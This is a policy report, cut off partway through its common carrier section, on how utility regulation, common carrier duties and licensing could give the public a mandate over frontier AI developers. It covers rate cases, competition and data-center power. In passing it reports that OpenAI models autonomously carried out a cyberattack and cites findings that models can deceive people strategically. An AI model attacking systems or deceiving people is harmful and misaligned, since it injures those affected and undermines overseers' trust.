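# Public Utility, Common Carrier and Licensing Regimes for AI Developers

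## What a public mandate over AI development would require

Public utility regulation, common carrier duties and licensing are three ways governments control private companies that the public depends on. Under public utility regulation, a public body supervises the prices, service and investments of a company that supplies something essential, such as electricity. A common carrier, such as a railroad or a telephone company, must serve everyone who seeks its service, on reasonable terms and without unjust discrimination. A license is permission that a government grants in advance and can revoke, for an activity that is unlawful without it, such as broadcasting over the airwaves.

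Legal scholars, politicians and some AI executives now discuss extending these regimes to frontier developers, the companies whose AI models are among the most capable, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. *AI as a Public Utility* (Sitaraman, 2026), a primer on the subject, opens with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that he sees a future in which intelligence is a utility like electricity or water.

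For now the companies make the main decisions themselves. Fortune (2025) reported that when a television interviewer asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who had elected him and Altman, he answered, "No one. Honestly, no one." In September 2026 the heads of the frontier companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) describes as a voluntary agreement to self-regulate. *AI takes on great experiment in self-rule* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) calls the federal government "largely hands-off", although the White House has since told the companies that they must report security incidents and remedy any harm.

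### The decisions at issue

Five decisions matter most, and they differ a good deal in how visible they are and how easily anyone can undo them.

A developer first decides whether to start or continue a large training run, the long computation that produces a model. ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026) reports that OpenAI suspended some of its training in August 2026 after its models autonomously carried out a cyberattack. The company made that choice itself. The following month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the kind of training in which a model learns from scored attempts. Ideally the documentation would amount to a "safety case", an evidence-based argument about risk like those used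 in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI is writing its own framework for this.

A developer then decides whether to use the model internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines internal deployment as making a system available only within the organization that developed it. Staff may use versions without the refusals and filters that customers encounter, and the system may have permission to write experimental code or launch training runs. According to *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), companies already use models internally, sometimes long before release, and may have strong reasons never to release their most advanced ones. Customers, journalists and rivals notice when a released product misbehaves, but they can't observe a model used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper also point out that a model used for internal research shapes the products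 the public gets later. An approval requirement that applies only at release would not cover any of this internal use.

When people talk about regulating AI, most have in mind the decision to release it to customers, but the companies treat release as one stage among several. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, sets out separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. When a developer releases a model, it also decides who gets access and at what price. It can give favored partners early access, refuse a customer, or charge more than a school or a small competitor can afford.

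The last decision is whether to publish the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. Once the weights are published, anyone can download them and run the model. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but it cannot recall weights that thousands of people have copied, so any public approval must come before publication.

### What counts as a mandate

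A public mandate is authority to make a consequential decision, which the public grants through a process it can follow and influence, and which it can withdraw. Three other things can be mistaken for a public mandate.

Consumer demand for AI is widespread, but it cannot substitute for a public mandate. Paying for a chatbot shows that the service is worth the price to the buyer. It does not authorize anything on behalf of people who did not buy it and who may bear some of the risk, and internal deployment has no buyers at all. Opinion polls cannot substitute for a mandate either. *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) cites an October 2026 survey in which 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans wanted stricter AI regulation, and Austin cites another in which 86% of Americans would support independent safety standards even if these slowed development. These results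 are good evidence that people want a mandate, but no official has to act on a poll, and a question about "stricter regulation" does not settle whether a particular company may start a particular training run.

Companies also consult the public directly. *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) describes how Meta once let users vote on some of Facebook's policies, an experiment that failed because of low turnout. Meta later set up an Oversight Board to rule on disputes about removing content, and filled it with elite lawyers, former policymakers and civil society figures who had no direct connection to the platform's users. Frazier warns of "participation washing", in which consultation becomes a token exercise. Even sincere consultation is structurally flawed, because the company picks the question and can end the consultation.

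Expert approval does not amount to a public mandate. Specialists at a company, a university or the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, can estimate how much a model would help someone attack a power grid. But they have no special standing to say how much of that risk everyone else should accept in return for the benefits. That is a value judgment, which testing cannot confirm or refute. Altman made one when he said, in an interview that Austin quotes, that "the world should accept some bad things happening for the benefits".

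OpenAI's proposals for "democratic governance" only partly overlap with a public mandate. *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, from October 2026, calls for common rules on transparency and accountability and for stronger public institutions that would evaluate models before deployment. It also calls for governments to impose security requirements and help pace development. Much of this would give the government more information than it has now, but evaluation amounts to approval only if the evaluator, or someone who receives the results, can block deployment.

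### Agencies, delegation, and notice and comment

Legislatures rarely approve individual projects. They create agencies and give them power to act, which lawyers call delegation. Agencies are public bodies with a defined task, staffed by officials who are not directly elected. The state commissions that oversee electricity companies are one example. According to the Office of the Federal Register's *A Guide to the Rulemaking Process* (2013), the United States Congress passes a law that authorizes an agency to regulate certain activities or directs it to solve a particular problem, and the agency may not go beyond what the law allows.

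Suppose Congress required a license to start a training run above some size, and told an agency to grant licenses to developers who could show adequate safeguards. The statute would leave the agency to define "adequate" by rule, normally through a procedure called notice and comment. The *Administrative Procedure Act*, as reproduced by the National Archives, sets out the steps. The agency publishes a notice of the proposed rule and cites its legal authority to make it. Interested people can then send in written data, views or arguments. After considering them, the agency issues the final rule with a statement of its basis and purpose, generally at least thirty days before the rule takes effect. Anyone interested may later petition the agency to amend or repeal it.

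The Act sets no length for the comment period. An executive order recommends at least 60 days, according to Harvard EELP's *Regulatory Process Summary* (2025), while the Office of the Federal Register says the period usually runs 30 to 60 days, or 180 or more for complicated rules. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Inside the Federal Rulemaking Process* (2021) stresses that members of the public can compel an agency to consider and respond to their views, and that a court can make an agency start over if it neglects its duties.

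An agency must base a rule on the whole record, including scientific data and expert opinion, and may not choose it because more people wrote in for it than against it. One well-documented objection from a biologist can therefore count for more than ten thousand form letters. Notice and comment is a good way to gather information, but it poorly measures what the public wants.

Notice and comment also has gaps that matter for AI. It does not apply to military or foreign affairs functions, or to government contracts and grants, and an agency can skip it for "good cause", such as an emergency. A government could therefore often steer AI developers through its purchasing, or on military grounds, without asking for comments. The procedure is also meant for general rules. US law treats a decision on one company's license application as an individual case, and whether outsiders can take part depends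 largely on the statute that created the license. The public might help write the rule on adequate safeguards but have no part in deciding whether a given developer has met it.

### Six tests

The six tests below for a public mandate are this report's own. They draw on administrative law, which governs government agencies, and on democratic theory, especially the idea that people who live under a power should be able to grant it and take it back.

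1. An elected legislature has made the decision subject to approval. A voluntary accord fails this test, and so does a demand from the executive that has no statute behind it.
2. There is a public standard. Anyone can read, before the decision, what a developer has to show.
3. Affected people get a hearing. These include people who would bear the risk or lose access, and they need to come in early enough for their evidence to change the result.
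4. The public body publishes its reasons. It may have to withhold some details, since an account of how a model could help build a weapon is itself dangerous, but a bare yes or no is not enough.
5. A court can review the decision. The court does not judge for itself whether a model is safe. It checks that the body stayed within the statute and reasoned from the evidence. If only rejected applicants can sue, review will tend to push the body toward approval.
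6. The body can refuse, and can revoke an approval it has given. Revocation achieves little once weights are public, so there the power to refuse has to do nearly all the work.

Austin proposes a shorter minimum, that governance be representative, transparent and accountable. The longer list is easier to check against a statute. It also helps in judging hybrid arrangements such as the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are building and funding to coordinate testing before release and the reporting of incidents. They modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers police themselves. As Austin observes, that works only because a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, oversees it, and the AI body has no such overseer. The AI body would therefore fail the first test on the longer list even if its own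 testing were excellent.

The six tests concern who had the authority to decide, not whether the decision was wise. A public body could pass all six and still approve a dangerous model or refuse a useful one.

### The view that only elections confer a mandate

Some people will think the list too generous to agencies. They believe only an election confers a mandate, because only an election gives every adult an equal say. People who file comments are self-selected, many are paid professionals, and nobody chose them to speak for anyone else. Officials are still unelected even if they listen to these comments and explain their decisions at length. On this view, the legislature should settle the important questions itself and leave the details to agencies. US constitutional law contains a mild version of this position, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow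 when it delegates power.

The view is right that procedure cannot create authority, which is why the first test requires a legislature to act. But it relies too heavily on elections. A vote for a candidate combines positions on taxes, wars and many other issues. Schneier and Sanders report that voters came out of the November 2026 elections split over which party would best control AI, even though majorities in both parties wanted stricter regulation. That result is hard to read as an instruction about training runs or weights. Elections also come at fixed intervals, and a developer may need an answer between them.

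Frazier doubts Congress for other reasons, arguing that it lacks the capacity for so technical a task and that much of the public would reflexively reject whatever it decided. Frazier proposes instead a council of 100 randomly selected citizens who would serve for two years, after three months of briefing, and choose three "constitutions", the documents that specify the values a model should follow. Developers would have to adopt one of the three to qualify for federal contracts that required it. The council would give ordinary people more direct influence than any comment period does. But it could not stop a developer from training or releasing a model, because the developer could decline the contracts, and it would decide only how models should behave, not whether companies may build them.

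The remaining disagreement is about how specific the legislature has to be. Someone who holds the elections-only view can accept the first test as the source of authority and the other five as protections against its misuse. They will also want a strict second test, because a standard as loose as "the public interest" leaves most of the choice to the agency.

### Three regimes, three questions

The three regimes attach to different decisions.

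| Regime | Question it answers | AI decisions it bears on most directly |
|---|---|---|
| Public utility regulation | On what terms does a company supply a service? | Price, quality of service, investment |
| Common carrier duties | Whom must a company serve? | Access to a released model |
| Licensing | Who may act at all? | Training, internal use, release, publication of weights |

In practice, one company can fall under all three categories. Sitaraman uses "public utility" for the whole family of industries, from railroads and banks to broadcasting, and stresses that lawmakers never regulated them all the same way. The table defines the term more narrowly to distinguish powers that a legislature can grant separately. For example, a regulator may control what a developer charges for a model but not whether the developer trains the next one.

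All three regimes can leave a company in private hands and constrain it by law, whereas public ownership gives the public a share of the company and a vote in running it. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, describes a bill of June 18, 2026 that would take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax. A seven-member commission would vote those shares to block decisions that hurt the public.

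## Public utility regulation and whether it fits AI developers

American law has never had a fixed list of public utilities. Sitaraman counts wharves, slaughterhouses and the blacksmiths who shod horses among the businesses that lawmakers once regulated this way. Between 1877 and 1944, the Supreme Court worked out which businesses a government may regulate as public utilities and how far it may go in setting their prices.

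### Three cases that drew the boundary

In the early 1870s, much of the grain from the western states passed through Chicago on its way east. Nine firms controlled the city's fourteen large grain elevators and agreed on storage prices every year. Illinois capped those prices by law and required the operators to hold licenses. Ira Munn and George Scott ran an elevator without a license, charged more than the cap, and were fined $100.

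In *Munn v. Illinois* (1877) the Court upheld the law. Chief Justice Morrison Waite took a phrase from Matthew Hale, a seventeenth-century English judge, and wrote that private property becomes "affected with a public interest" when its owner uses it in a way that matters to the whole community. The owner must then accept public control for as long as that use continues. Waite left the price to the legislature and wrote that people who thought it had abused its power "must resort to the polls, not to the courts."

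Justice Stephen Field objected in dissent that the public has some interest in almost every business, so a legislature could use this test to fix the price of anything. For the next half century the Court tried to distinguish businesses in which the public had a special interest from ordinary private ones, with less and less success. As late as 1932 it struck down an Oklahoma law that required a state certificate to open an ice plant, because it considered ice-making an ordinary private business.

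The Supreme Court stopped trying to define a fixed category of businesses "affected with a public interest" in *Nebbia v. New York* (1934). New York had set a minimum price of nine cents for a quart of milk, to keep dairy farmers solvent during the Depression. Leo Nebbia, a grocer in Rochester, sold two quarts and a loaf of bread for eighteen cents, the minimum for the milk alone. The justices accepted that the milk trade was not a public utility in the usual sense, but they upheld his conviction. They held that no closed category existed and that a legislature may control prices in any industry if it has a reasonable purpose and does not act arbitrarily.

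After *Nebbia*, Congress would not have to convince a court that a language model resembles a grain elevator before regulating its price. AI developers could still raise other constitutional objections, such as a free speech challenge to a rule that affected a model's output. But whether to treat developers as utilities is mainly a policy question.

*Federal Power Commission v. Hope Natural Gas* (1944) dealt with how low a regulator may set prices. The commission had ordered Hope, a West Virginia gas company, to cut its charges by about $3.6 million a year. Hope valued its property at $66 million, based largely on what replacing it would cost. The commission valued it at about half that, based on what Hope had actually spent. The Supreme Court sided with the commission, saying that the result matters more than the method. Rates must give investors a return comparable to what they could earn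 in businesses of similar risk, and must let the company stay creditworthy and raise capital.

Justice William O. Douglas also pointed out that the Hope company's approach was circular. A utility's value depends on the prices it may charge, so a regulator can't derive the prices from the value. The same problem would arise immediately for AI developers, because investors value them on the expectation of very large future revenues. Under *Hope*, a regulator could ignore that valuation and start from what the developer had spent.

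### What electricity commissions approve

City councils were the first to regulate electricity companies, by granting them franchises to run wires along the streets. In 1907 Wisconsin and New York gave the job to state commissions, and about thirty other states did the same within a decade. Part of the industry wanted state regulation, including Samuel Insull, who ran Chicago's main electricity company and had argued since 1898 that states should set prices and, in return, protect companies from competition.

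The resulting arrangement still exists in many states. In exchange for the exclusive right to sell power in a territory, a company must serve everyone there and give up control over its prices and largest investments. In states where a single investor-owned company generates, transmits and sells the electricity, the state commission sets retail prices, approves major capital spending and reviews the company's long-range plans, while a federal commission handles wholesale power and interstate transmission (Glosser 2026, *How State Utility Regulators Are Shaping AI Infrastructure Deployment*). State commissions also set service standards, such as how quickly a company must restore power and when it may disconnect someone who has not paid.

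Before a utility builds a power plant, it needs a certificate of public convenience and necessity, in which its regulatory commission finds that the public needs the facility. Customers will pay for the plant for decades, so objections should come before construction. The commission can compare the plant with a smaller one, with power from elsewhere, or with paying customers to use less, and it can refuse the certificate. This is the power in utility law that comes closest to approval of a frontier training run.

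### Inside a rate case

Commissions set prices in a proceeding called a rate case, which is more like a trial than notice-and-comment rulemaking. The company files its proposed prices with sworn testimony and accounts for a "test year", twelve months of costs used to represent the period when the prices will apply. The commission normally suspends the proposed prices while it investigates.

Other parties can then ask to intervene, usually by showing that the outcome will affect them in some specific way. Many states pay for a consumer advocate who represents households. Factories that use a lot of power often intervene, as do cities, environmental groups and competing suppliers. The commission's staff may also appear with its own experts. Intervenors can demand documents, file testimony, cross-examine the company's witnesses and appeal the result. A customer who does not intervene can write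 in or speak at a public hearing but has none of those rights. Many cases end in a settlement among the parties, which the commission must still approve. Otherwise, the commission issues a written order with its reasons. The process often takes most of a year.

Rate cases do well on the six tests for a public mandate set out earlier. They rest on a statute, include a hearing and end in a reasoned decision that a court can review, and the regulator has a real power to refuse. They are weakest on the public standard, since many statutes require little more than that prices be "just and reasonable". Taking part is also expensive, because intervenors will struggle to challenge a company's figures without a lawyer and an accountant.

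The commission's main task is to decide how much money the company may collect in a year. Leaving out taxes, the formula is:

Revenue allowed = operating costs + depreciation + (allowed return × rate base)

Operating costs are what the company spends on wages, fuel and repairs, and customers repay them without any markup. Depreciation pays back the original investment in installments over the life of the equipment. The rate base is the part of the investment that customers have not yet paid back, and the allowed return is the percentage that investors earn on it. All of the profit comes from this return. The commission divides the total among households, shops and factories and turns each share into a price.

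Two doctrines limit what a utility can charge its customers for. A commission can disallow the cost of an imprudent investment, meaning one that was unreasonable given what the company knew at the time. Many commissions also exclude plant that isn't "used and useful", such as a half-built power station. In both cases the investors lose the money. But the company may generally still spend its investors' money on such projects, unless another rule forbids it.

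### The formula applied to chips

Electricity companies own long-lasting equipment such as dams, poles and transformers, while AI companies depend on chips that lose their value quickly. The table shows the first year of an imaginary company that has invested $100 billion, spends $20 billion a year on operations and is allowed to earn a 10% return. It compares two assumptions about how long the company's equipment lasts, with depreciation spread evenly over that time.

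| First year | Assets last 4 years | Assets last 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs | $20 billion | $20 billion |
| Depreciation | $25 billion | $2.5 billion |
| Return (10% of $100 billion) | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Revenue allowed | $55 billion | $32.5 billion |

In the first year, the company with short-lived assets has to collect about 70% more from its customers, although both companies invested the same amount and earn the same profit. Its allowed revenue falls to $52.5 billion in the second year because customers have paid back a quarter of the investment, so the return applies only to the remaining $75 billion. After four years it needs new equipment and the cycle starts again.

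For an AI developer, the estimate of how long chips last would therefore matter more than the rate of return, the usual point of dispute in electricity cases. If the commission assumes ten years and the chips are obsolete after four, customers will have paid only $10 billion a year in depreciation, and $60 billion will still be on the books when the chips are worthless. Either investors lose that money or customers pay for equipment that no longer serves them. This error is easy to make because new chips arrive quickly. Narechania and Sitaraman (2024), in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, report that Nvidia released the A100 in 2020 at $10,000 and the H100 in 2022 at $40,000, with an estimated three times the performance. A rate case lasts most of a year, so a commission could be finishing its inquiry into one generation of chips as the next went on sale.

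The formula also treats owning and renting differently. A developer would earn a return on computers it buys, because they count toward its rate base, but not on computers it rents from a cloud company, because rent is an operating cost. Developers now do both, and utility regulation would give them a reason to buy rather than rent.

Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson, two economists at the RAND Corporation, described the general problem in 1962. Suppose investors would be satisfied with 8% and the commission allows 10%. Every additional $10 billion of plant then brings in $200 million a year more than investors require, whether or not the plant was the cheapest way to serve customers. If managers instead find $200 million of savings in operations, the next rate case hands the savings to customers. In Averch and Johnson's model, the company behaves as if capital cost less than it does. Where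 r is the true cost of capital and s is the allowed return, the company acts as if the cost were

r − λ(s − r) / (1 − λ)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that reflects how tightly the profit limit binds. As long as s is greater than r, the company buys too much equipment and too little of everything else.

Economists have found mixed evidence on the size of this effect. It disappears if the commission sets the return at the true cost of capital, and long gaps between rate cases weaken it because the company keeps any savings in the meantime. Critics of electricity companies still make the same complaint. *Gridlocked* (2026), by Groundwork Collaborative, an advocacy group that favors public power, blames the utility model for rewarding inefficient building and rate increases.

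In AI, the bias could cause harm beyond wasted money. Computing power is the main physical input to more capable models, and under this formula companies would earn a profit on it but not on the salaries of people who test models for danger. The formula would therefore reward companies for building larger clusters, even if the regulator was worried about the pace of AI development.

Some regulators avoid this by capping prices directly. When Britain privatized British Telecom in 1984, it let the company raise prices by inflation minus a fixed percentage and keep whatever it saved. For AI, the regulator would have to guess that percentage years ahead in an industry where costs have dropped very fast, and if it guessed too low, the cap wouldn't hold prices down.

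### Whether the service is essential

The argument for treating AI developers as utilities assumes that the public depends on their services, that competition can't keep the companies in check, and that public supervision would improve matters. On the first premise, Sitaraman describes features that utilities often share, though not a checklist. Other businesses tend to use their services as inputs, and something usually limits competition among them.

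AI fits the description of an input fairly well. Companies sell access to it by the token, a fragment of text. Rosalsky's *AI tokens could become the kilowatt-hour of the AI age* (2026) reports that economists have begun using token counts to track AI's spread through the economy. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* describes countless startups that depend on models from a few companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Cohen's *Public Utility for What?* (2026) cites a survey in which more than half of American adults said they used generative AI.

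People can use a service widely without depending on it, though. A household without electricity loses its lights and often its heat, and it has no other supplier. Someone who loses access to one chatbot can usually open another within a minute. A business that has built its product around a single model is more dependent, especially if its staff no longer know how to do the work without one. Its position resembles that of the farmers and grain dealers in *Munn*, who could not get to market without the elevators. The premise of dependence holds for some business customers today and will probably hold for many more, but it is much less convincing for consumers. Both groups may also need AI in general without needing any particular company's model.

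### Whether competition can discipline it

Narechania and Sitaraman, law professors at Berkeley and Vanderbilt, give the most detailed argument that competition will fail. They divide the industry into four layers and examine each.

The bottom layer of the AI technology stack is hardware. One estimate puts Nvidia's share of the market for AI graphics chips at 80 to 95%, and Equitable Growth's *The AI Technology Stack* (2025) puts it above 80%. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures Nvidia's chips, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to produce the smallest chips. Those machines cost up to $200 million each. Above hardware is the cloud, the rented computing power on which models run, where Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate. The third layer contains the models, their training data and the means of accessing them. At the top are applications, where new companies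 often appear but depend on all the layers below.

Narechania and Sitaraman's argument about models rests partly on natural monopoly. *Regulating AI as a Natural Monopoly*, a summary of an interview with Narechania, defines a natural monopoly as a market that one firm can supply more efficiently than several because of high fixed costs and economies of scale. Suppose training a model costs $10 billion, and serving every customer costs another $10 billion no matter how many companies divide the work. One company can do both for $20 billion, while two companies that each train a model spend $30 billion in total to provide the same service. Narechania and Sitaraman add that a widely used model can collect data from its users, improve, and attract more users, so an early lead may grow. They conclude that in some fields, perhaps many, only one or a few foundation models will survive for each type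 of application.

The comparison with power lines is flawed, however. A second set of wires down the same street is pure waste because it delivers identical electricity, whereas a second model is a different product, and rivalry between the two is one reason both improve. The fixed cost also recurs quickly. An electricity company that has built a grid is safe from challengers for decades, but a developer whose model is a year old has to spend again to stay competitive, which gives rivals a chance to overtake it.

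Rivals have so far taken market share from OpenAI. Menlo Ventures, which has invested in Anthropic, estimated in December 2025 that OpenAI's share of business spending on language models had dropped from 50% in 2023 to 27%, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 40% and Google's from 7% to 21%. If OpenAI were a natural monopolist, it would not have lost almost half its share in two years. Meta, Amazon, France's Mistral and several Chinese companies also develop general-purpose models, and open-weight models have kept up better than Narechania and Sitaraman expected.

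Prices have also come down. OpenAI charged $30 per million input tokens for GPT-4 when it was released in March 2023, and $1.25 for GPT-5, a much better model, when it was released in August 2025. The price of output tokens fell from $60 to $10. These figures overstate the savings, because newer models often use many more tokens to work through a problem. Investors are also covering part of the cost, so some of today's prices may be lower than the companies can sustain. If funding ran out and weaker developers closed, the survivors could raise prices.

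By the same Menlo estimate, three companies hold 88% of the market, which is a tight oligopoly, and the cost of entry has risen. Meta trained one of its 2023 models on about $25 million worth of Nvidia chips, by Narechania and Sitaraman's account, and a frontier training run now takes far more. Their prediction that only a few developers will survive may therefore be right, even though no company has a monopoly now. On the current evidence, the case for having regulators set model prices is weak. It would be much stronger if prices stayed well above costs for several years and customers could not easily switch.

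The cloud is a better candidate. Its product is fairly standard, three sellers dominate the market, switching between them is expensive, and each also sells AI services that compete with its customers'. Tech Policy Press' *Why the Cloud Should Be a Public Utility* compares it with the railroads, which secretly gave Standard Oil rebates of up to 50% while farmers and small businesses paid full price. Hardware is at least as concentrated, but buyers can resell chips. Sitaraman notes that utilities tend to sell services, which give the seller more power because they can't be traded. American regulators would also struggle to set prices for companies based in Taiwan and the Netherlands.

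### Whether supervision would help

The main alternative to utility regulation is antitrust law, which lets governments and competitors sue companies that abuse their market power. Narechania and Sitaraman consider it too slow. A case can take years and deals with one company's conduct at a time, and by the time it ends, the market may have changed irreversibly. They prefer rules that apply from the start. They also expect an agency to understand the technology better than judges do and to involve the public more in its decisions.

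They propose requiring companies to deal fairly with customers who are also competitors, making it easier to switch between providers, and having the government offer its own computing power. They mention rate setting mainly as a backup for access rules, since a company could otherwise shut out a customer by charging an extremely high price. The tool they consider easiest to enforce is structural separation, which bars a company from certain lines of business. In 1906 Congress prohibited railroads from carrying goods produced by companies in which they had a stake, so that railroads would have no reason to favor their own freight. A similar rule for AI would bar cloud companies from developing models.

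That idea now has a sponsor in Congress. *Rep. Jayapal Proposes Glass Steagall-Style Split Between AI Infrastructure and Systems* (Saxena, 2026) reports that Representative Pramila Jayapal of Washington wants to separate ownership of AI infrastructure from ownership of AI systems, as Congress separated commercial from investment banking after the 1929 crash. She said that Amazon, which has its headquarters in her district, would have to keep one and sell the other. Her plan also calls for federal charters and safety testing, which separation alone would not provide.

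Electricity commissions gave each company a monopoly and then supervised it, whereas Narechania and Sitaraman want to use utility law to bring in more AI competitors. Their earlier draft (Narechania and Sitaraman 2023) also had a heading for entry restrictions and licensing requirements, which they dropped from the published article. People who fear high prices will want more developers, while those who fear that developers are racing each other and cutting back on testing may prefer fewer. An exclusive franchise like those given to electricity companies would end the race, but it would also leave one company in control of a very powerful technology, with only one commission supervising it.

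Supporters of utility regulation want it to solve different problems. Jacobin's *Treat AI Like a Public Utility*, from July 2025, calls for it alongside a public jobs program for displaced workers, and opens with the dangers of AI. It cites OpenAI's finding that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, and a report for the state of California on growing evidence that models can deceive people strategically. These dangers are good reasons for some kind of public control, but regulating prices and service standards would do little to reduce them, because a cheap and reliable model could help a novice make a pathogen just as well as an expensive one.

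Supervision would probably help where a dominant supplier mistreats the businesses that depend on it. Price setting could be worth keeping in reserve in case competition collapses, but it is the wrong tool for the hazards that worry many of the people who call for a public utility.

### Cohen's criticism

Julie Cohen, a law professor at Georgetown, argues that the utility model is too narrow even for governing utilities. Cohen finds that scholars use the term for three things: a kind of resource, a kind of regulation, and the whole set of decisions about how to provide infrastructure for the public. This confusion obscures a gap in utility law, which pays close attention to who can get the service and on what terms but largely lets companies decide what goes into the service and how to design it.

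An electrical grid can run on coal, nuclear power, water, wind or sunlight. Customers get the same current from each source, but the consequences for everyone else differ greatly. Cohen notes that the United States controls pollution from power plants mainly through the Clean Air Act and the Clean Water Act, which are separate from utility law. Another body of law protects critical infrastructure from breakdown and attack. Cohen adds that companies protected by the old utility arrangements have been some of the loudest opponents of redesigning the energy system to address climate change.

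Data is the neglected input for AI. Cohen argues that generative AI models present invented information as fact and produce antisocial content because of the data they are trained on. In Cohen's account, that data comes from online platforms designed to track people and hold their attention, so the faults are already in it. Opening such a model to everyone at a fair price would spread those faults more evenly. Cohen also worries that proposals to give more developers access to computing power in large data centers, though perhaps sensible, could commit the whole industry to a design that needs enormous amounts of energy.

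The criticism is strong against price and access rules but weaker against certificates and long-range planning, which let commissions ask what kind of plant a company intends to build and whether an alternative would do. A legislature could include data quality or safety in the standard for granting a certificate. But the commission would then be running a licensing system, and it would need expertise that utility accountants have not needed.

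Cohen's explanation of the failures is also open to dispute. Developers train a model extensively after it has learned from its original data, and some of its bad behavior may come from that later training. The point about utility law still holds, because price regulation governs neither the data nor the later training.

### Data centers and the commissions

State utility commissions already have some power over AI because data centers need electricity. Flood (2026), in *Governing the Grid*, cites forecasts that peak demand in the United States will grow by 103 to 197 gigawatts by 2030, with data centers the largest single source of new consumption. If a commission approves power plants for the high forecast and demand grows by less, households may end up paying for plants that nobody needs. Electricity bills are already a political issue, and Groundwork Collaborative reports that retail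 energy bills have risen nearly 40% since 2020.

Commissions usually spread the cost of new infrastructure over all customers. This works when demand grows gradually, but a single data center can require as much investment as an entire existing class of customers. By early 2026, according to Glosser, 27 states had bills pending on how to handle such large new users. Idaho's law, which was due to take effect in July 2026, is among the clearest. New users above 50 megawatts can get service only under a contract that the commission has approved. The contract must not harm other customers, and the new user must pay for all the generation and transmission that the utility would not otherwise have needed. The user must also put up financial security in case it leaves early or never uses the power it asked for.

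*The Hidden Regulators*, a report from New York University's CSMaP research center, draws on interviews with utility commissioners and staff in 12 states. It identifies five kinds of authority that commissions have over data centers: making rules, setting rates, issuing permits, planning and advising. This authority is indirect, since commissions regulate the electricity company and not the data center, but it can determine whether and where a data center is built. The report encourages people who work on AI policy to take part, though the right hearing may be hard to find, even when it is open to the public, because of a clumsy website and an uninformative title.

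Utility commission proceedings are a hard case for anyone who wants a public mandate over AI, because they give the public a real procedure. Residential customers worried about their electricity bills may have an advocate who can question witnesses, and the commission must give reasons that a court can review. If electricity limits the growth of AI, a commission that delays a power plant also delays AI. No other public body in the United States holds such regular and open hearings on a matter so closely tied to the expansion of frontier computing.

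A utility commission's hearing on power for a data center is about the effect on the grid. The commission treats two data centers with the same demand for power alike, even if one will run a hospital's records system and the other will train a model that can break into such systems. A resident who thinks the second data center should not exist has to object on grid-related grounds, such as transformer capacity or reserve margins. A commission that refused power because it objected to the model would probably exceed its statutory authority, and a court could overturn the decision. The developer could also generate its own electricity or move to a state where the commission is more willing to approve the supply.

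Commissions supervise AI when electricity companies use it. In September 2026, New York's commission decided to require electricity companies to report on their AI use twice a year, according to *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (The News International, 2026). *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI* (King, 2026) lists uses such as inspections, outage modeling and customer service. The commission can therefore ask how an electricity company predicts a blackout, but it has no authority over the developer of the model the company uses to predict it.

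A legislature could widen the commissions' mandate, but they already have trouble doing their present job. The Federation of American Scientists' *Rethinking State Regulators in Climate and Affordability Agendas* (2026) argues that the commissions need to be upgraded, and in some cases redesigned, to regulate in the public interest. It would also be odd for fifty state commissions to supervise a few companies that sell the same models everywhere.

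### The decisions utility law covers

If Congress gave a federal commission full utility powers over frontier developers, the commission would have clear authority over their prices, the reliability of their service and, through the access rules that usually accompany such powers, whom they serve. A certificate requirement would also let it refuse large investments such as new data centers, and Congress could extend the requirement to training runs. The usual grounds for refusal would be that customers did not need the project or could not afford it.

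The commission's other powers over training would be weaker. It could keep the cost of a reckless or failed training run out of customers' prices, but without a certificate requirement the developer could go ahead with its investors' money. A model that only the company's own staff use has no customers and no price, so in a rate case the commission could decide little about it beyond how to divide up the costs. The commission would also have no price to set when a developer gives away a model's weights.

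Utility law could interfere with safety. A utility generally needs permission to stop providing a service, because people depend on it. An AI developer that discovered a dangerous ability in a released model might want to withdraw the model within the hour. The law would need an exception for emergencies, and someone would have to decide what counts as one.

The United States has dealt with a similar problem in nuclear power by dividing the decision. A state commission considers whether customers need a new nuclear plant and should pay for it, while the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission decides whether the reactor is safe enough to build and operate. In 1983 the Supreme Court let California keep a moratorium on new nuclear plants because it accepted the state's reasons as economic. It said radiation safety was a matter for the federal government. A utility commission for AI would do the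 states' part of this work, and a separate regulator would still need to decide whether a model is safe to build.

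## Common carrier duties and access to AI models

Common carrier law requires a carrier to serve all comers on reasonable terms, which protects customers from refusals of service that a price cap would not prevent. It also prohibits unjust discrimination among customers. A carrier may still treat customers differently if it has a good reason for each difference. Railroads charged more to carry a ton of silk than a ton of coal, and telegraph companies charged less for messages sent at night.

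### Who counts as a common carrier

The usual American test for common carrier status comes from a case about two-way radios. In the mid-1970s the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates interstate communications, set aside frequencies for companies that would run radio dispatch systems for other businesses. It classed these companies as private operators rather than common carriers and barred the states from deciding who could enter the market. An association of state utility commissioners challenged the decision and lost.

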